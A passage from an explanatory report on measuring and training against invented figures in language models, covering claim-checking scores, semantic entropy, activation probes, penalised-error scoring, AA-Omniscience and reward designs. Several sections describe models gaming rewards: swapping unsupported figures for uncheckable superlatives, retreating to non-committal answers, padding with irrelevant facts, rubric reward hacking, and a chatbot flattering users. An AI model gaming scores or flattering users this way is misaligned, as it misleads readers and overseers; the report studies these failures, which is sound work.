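Neither *FActScore* nor *VeriScore* specifies how to treat a superlative such as "the most thoughtful training programme in the industry", so the result depends on which statements each program extracts. *FActScore* checks every relevant statement for support, so it would probably count this one as unsupported. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed *VeriScore* to extract only verifiable claims and leave out opinions, so it would probably not score this one.

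Take the answer with 16 supported and four unsupported claims. A writer could add four unverifiable superlatives to it, or could replace the four unsupported claims with superlatives:

| Change to the answer | Superlatives dropped: precision | F1@64 | Superlatives counted as unsupported: precision | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Four superlatives added | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
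| Four unsupported claims replaced by superlatives | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

If a program that checks claims against sources drops superlatives, adding them doesn't lower the precision score, and replacing a checkable false figure with vague praise produces a perfect score. Counting superlatives as unsupported fixes this, but it also penalises opinions that nobody would mistake for facts. Reporting the number of dropped claims beside the score would avoid both problems.

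Test designers also leave out some claims because they are hard to pin down. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) generated claims from 434 tables of official statistics on countries. It excluded claims that something is unique, because a program could not easily find interesting and unambiguous examples. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a checker can handle a claim like "the only bank in Europe to offer this".

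How claims with insufficient evidence are counted can affect a score even more. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4 percent of claims, refuted about 1 percent, and was insufficient for 30.5 percent. Precision is 68 percent if the claims with insufficient evidence count against the models, and 98 percent if they are left out. Some of these claims are probably true but obscure and others invented, but the evidence doesn't show which.

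### Repeated sampling

When there is no source to consult, or no time to find one, a quicker test is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, a reader could tell without a source that at least two were wrong.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. Their method collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

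entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers ten times how many independent cafés a city has. If it says 2,611 four times, 1,900 three times, 3,200 twice and 800 once, the entropy is 1.28. If it gives the same number all ten times, the entropy is 0. Numbers need a tolerance here too, because the method has to decide whether 2,611 and 2,600 are the same answer.

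Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

The method cannot detect a fabrication that the model repeats every time. A model may repeat a false statistic because it appeared often in the training text, or give the same number each time because it fits the situation, without having learned it as a fact. For example, a chatbot that tells every pleasant and articulate user that they are in "the top 1–2%" would pass this test. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and did not claim that it catches systematic ones.

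Checking a figure with a different model helps only if the two models' errors are independent. Two models that were trained on the same web pages, or that both retrieve the KPMG report in a search, can give the same unsupported figure.

### Probes on internal activations

Probes can also check a model's activations for signs of fabrication while it writes, and they need only one answer from the model. Researchers train them on statements they have already checked against sources, but the finished probe works without sources.

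In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations word by word. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also take less compute, because the model does not have to generate its answer again. But the targets were mostly names and other specific items, so the result does not show how well a probe would flag an invented percentage.

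Probes can fail on errors unlike those in their training data. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on incorrect programs after preference training, and Pradhan and Goley's probes for impossible statistics barely worked on a new subject. A probe may also miss a false figure that the model absorbed from its training text, since recalling a common error could look the same internally as recalling a fact. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini don't have.

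Even a good detector raises many false alarms when invented figures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are invented, and a probe catches 70 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the genuine ones, rates roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.90. It would catch 35 invented figures, miss 15, and flag 95 genuine ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A writer could use the warnings to choose which 130 figures to look up first, but deleting everything the probe flagged would remove far more genuine figures than invented ones.

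## Scoring and training that penalise invented figures

Besides checking for invented figures after a model has written them, developers can try to prevent them by changing what tests and training reward. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, proposed one such change in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### The case for penalising errors

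Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. A model asked how many independent cafés a city has may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the right number, but guessing would still score 0.001 points on average, which is more than it would get for abstaining.

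Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

They propose that a test should state a confidence target, t, in its instructions. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t). Answering pays only if the expected score is above zero:

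p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer when p is greater than t and abstain when p is smaller.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's figure of 2 does not fit its formula.) At 90 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 60 percent, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9, while t = 0 gives ordinary marking, with no penalty for errors.

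Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets four right. Under ordinary marking, the guesser scores 64 and the abstaining model scores 60. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44 and the abstaining model still scores 60.

### Objections to threshold scoring

The American SAT penalised wrong answers for years, and several tests of hallucination have done the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but propose stating the penalty in the question and building it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. No single level of caution is best when the penalty is unstated, but a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty.

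*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with the proposal's own wording and a random t for each question. The model became more careful in general, giving fewer wrong answers as training went on, but the target in the prompt had almost no effect on how often it declined to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method intended to teach models to adapt to the stated target.

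Web search does not eliminate the problem, because a search can fail, and ordinary scoring then still rewards a guess.

The scheme is also crude. If a city has 2,611 cafés, "2,600" and "26,000" might both count as errors and receive the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a long answer with several errors needs finer-grained scoring.

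Threshold scoring has a more basic problem with rankings and superlatives, because it needs an answer key. Nobody can mark "the most thoughtful training programme in the industry" right or wrong, so no value of t can penalise it.

### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that does penalise errors. The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. A revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

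The test's main score, its index, runs from −100 to 100:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

An error costs as much as a correct answer earns, so this is threshold scoring with t = 0.5. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model gets two-thirds of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59 percent, it gives wrong answers to about a fifth of the whole test.

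The newest rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55 percent |
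| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11 percent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4 percent |

A high rate can go with wide knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly.

Which model looks best depends on the price of an error. Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48. Combined with their hallucination rates, those scores imply the following results, in percent of all questions:

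| | Correct | Incorrect | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 |

Opus scores higher than the other model under ordinary marking, but much lower when an error carries a 3-point penalty. The calculation assumes that both models would behave the same way under a different penalty, whereas Kalai and colleagues hope that a stated target would change how models behave.

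Scores have improved since the test began. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero on the index at launch. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. These figures predate the October revision, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent does not show that OpenAI's models have got worse.

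The test also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high position to fewer hallucinations. Including the test in a general ranking partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request, since developers watch general rankings more closely than specialist tests of hallucination.

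AA-Omniscience consists of direct questions with known answers. A model that declines to guess on these might still add an invented percentage to a report when nobody asked for a figure.

### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

The argument from test scores shows that guessing is the best strategy, but not that this is why models guess. Training experiments give more direct evidence because researchers can change the reward and see how the model's behaviour changes.

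*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward schemes for factual questions. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The second gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

The training method samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, all four replies score −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. If a group contains two correct answers, one error and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely.

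Averaged over four sets of questions, the results in percent were:

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
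| | Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. The three-way reward cut errors sharply, but Qwen also gave fewer correct answers than before training. On the hardest set of questions, it abstained about 91 percent of the time.

Some of the new caution was justified. On a group of difficult questions for which almost no training method produced correct answers, Llama declined 84.5 percent and answered the rest wrongly.

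Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention a, answering pays when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. The three rewards they tried therefore amount to three confidence thresholds. These results, again in percent, are for Llama on the set of questions used in training:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Correct among those answered |
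|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 15.4 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 68 |
| 0 | 50 | 24.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 74 |
| +0.5 | 75 | 33.7 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 76 |

The model declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts, but it still answered too readily at the highest threshold. If it had answered only the questions where it was at least 75 percent sure, and its confidence had been accurate, its average accuracy on those questions would have been well above 76 percent.

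Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining is best. They score models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same score that the zero reward trains for. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 does better, by 51.6 to 49.2. A developer has to decide how heavily to weigh errors before choosing between the two rewards.

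Training of this kind can also stall when every reply in a group is an abstention, because they all score zero and comparing them provides no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses how this signal can disappear in training that penalises errors, and proposes a fix.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

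reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer at 90 percent confidence scores −0.81, while a wrong answer at 10 percent scores only −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately. Choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it zero confidence earns 0.

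Some measures of confidence lack this property. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can encourage wrong answers. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more, with a reward of 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, but removed some of the paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

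| | Correct, same kind of question | Calibration gap | Correct, six other datasets | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 percent | 0.53 | 53.3 percent | 0.40 |
| Ordinary correctness reward | 63.0 percent | 0.37 | 53.9 percent | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 percent | 0.03 | 56.2 percent | 0.21 |

The calibration was almost perfect on familiar questions, with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. On other datasets, confidence was still off by 21 points on average, although ordinary training did much worse.

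This reward does not stop a model from writing invented figures. Since p² is never negative, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making as long as the stated confidence is low. A model trained this way might write "2,611 cafés (confidence 2 percent)", and someone who copies the number into a report could leave out the confidence level.

### Rewards for long answers

A report or biography contains many claims, so a single mark for the whole text is not enough. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward with three parts:

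reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims that a checking program extracts from the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web evidence supports. The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

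Adding 1 to T makes very short answers less attractive. An answer with a single supported claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 50 supported claims and no errors scores 50/51.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions:

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model's answer |
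|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 percent | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7 percent | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 percent |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 percent | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 percent |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 percent | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 percent |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 percent | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 percent |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 percent | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 percent |

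Four of the five trained versions cut the number of unsupported claims by 42 to 54 percent, but the fifth, which had the larger reward for detail, cut it by only 23 percent. All five had more supported claims than the original model. According to the paper, rewarding precision alone can make answers much shorter and less detailed, but these results do not show that. Detail did fall by about a quarter in an earlier stage that trained the model to imitate its own most accurate answers.

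The version with the highest precision scored worst with the judge, because the model had padded its answers with general facts that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then described immigration law at length.

The relevance judge corrected most of this. The version Chen and colleagues treat as their main result has no reward for detail. They had no human raters, so a program and two model judges decided what counted as accurate and useful. GPT-4o, which judged the final answers, was at least a different model from the training judge.

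### Vague claims as a way out

A model that loses points for wrong figures might stop giving figures without becoming any more honest. It could replace "2,611 cafés" with "several thousand cafés" or "one of the best café cities in Europe".

These two kinds of vagueness deserve different treatment. "Several thousand" is less precise, but anyone with a count can check it, and it may be the most precise figure the model can reliably give. Kalai and colleagues would prefer "sometime in autumn" to an invented birthday of 30 September, because they want the most useful answer for which the model's confidence is high enough. The superlative can't be checked but may still impress. In the bank advertisements, "one of the best banks in the nation" did as well with readers as a claim to be in the top 50.

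Some models have learned to give non-committal answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training on legal questions with a reward based on surface features of the text and no penalty for abstaining. It proves that a non-committal answer is the best strategy under any such reward, and the trained model moved towards such answers on every task. A score designed to expose this behaviour rose along with the reward. TruthRL did not penalise abstention either, but it checked whether answers were correct, and its models still answered many questions. This suggests that the main fault in the legal experiment was probably that its reward ignored correctness.

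Rewards for calibration can fail in a similar way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model stopped offering educated guesses under one reward based on the Brier score. A reward that scores only confidence gives a perfect score to "I don't know" with zero confidence. RLCR avoids this by also rewarding correct answers.

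*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) provides some evidence against the worry that a system scored on its forecasts will retreat to safe ones. A forecaster who says "30 percent chance of rain" every day, in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The researchers had a model give probabilities for claims such as "this program matches at least 2/8 I/O points", then retrained it on the outcomes. Over twelve rounds of 1,920 claims, its forecasts moved away from the average instead of towards it. The researchers acknowledge that a system free to choose its own claims could still choose easy ones, and a chatbot writing a report has that freedom.

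The reward used by Chen and colleagues shows how small the incentive against superlatives can be. Its checking program is a faster version of VeriScore, so it would probably skip most superlatives. Take an answer with 16 supported and four unsupported claims:

| What the model does with the four unsupported claims | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|
| Keeps them | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| Deletes them | 16/17 = 0.94 |
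| Replaces them with superlatives | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Replaces them with supported claims | 20/21 = 0.95 |

Superlatives get the same reward as honest deletion and almost the same reward as four real facts. With μ = 0.1, they would get the highest reward of the three if they made the judge prefer an answer it would otherwise have rejected. Chen and colleagues did not count superlatives, so their results don't show whether this happened.

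### Rubrics and developers' rules

Rubrics could penalise unsupported claims directly, but training on a rubric that doesn't can make answers less factually precise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the original when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when the same class of judges compared overall quality without it. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it listed things a good answer should contain, and the model supplied them at the expense of factual precision, relevance and brevity.

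*FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system that writes grant proposals, and its rubric includes a rule on statistics. Market or industry figures score 0 if they have no reference and appear in no credible source, 0.5 if the proposal names only a kind of source, and 1 if every figure has a named source that a reader can find. This rule covers invented market sizes in grant proposals well.

The same rule gives a full point to a proposal with no market statistics. A model could therefore replace an invented "$4.2 billion market" with "one of the world's most exciting markets" and raise its score from 0 to 1. Another rule checks the proposal's three most specific figures against the cited papers but requires only two to match, so a proposal with one invented figure can still get full marks.

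Artificial Analysis applies a much harsher penalty in its version of a legal test by the company Harvey. It checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if that work meets every criterion in the rubric. Good writing elsewhere therefore cannot compensate for an invented damages figure. An empty superlative would probably not be penalised, since it is unlikely to count as material.

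Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An invented figure stated as fact is usually a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not cover unverifiable superlatives, because they are neither right nor wrong.

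In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to have calibrated uncertainty, to admit when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model would also break this rule if it called a company's training programme the most thoughtful in its industry without having compared it with any other, even though nobody could prove the claim false.
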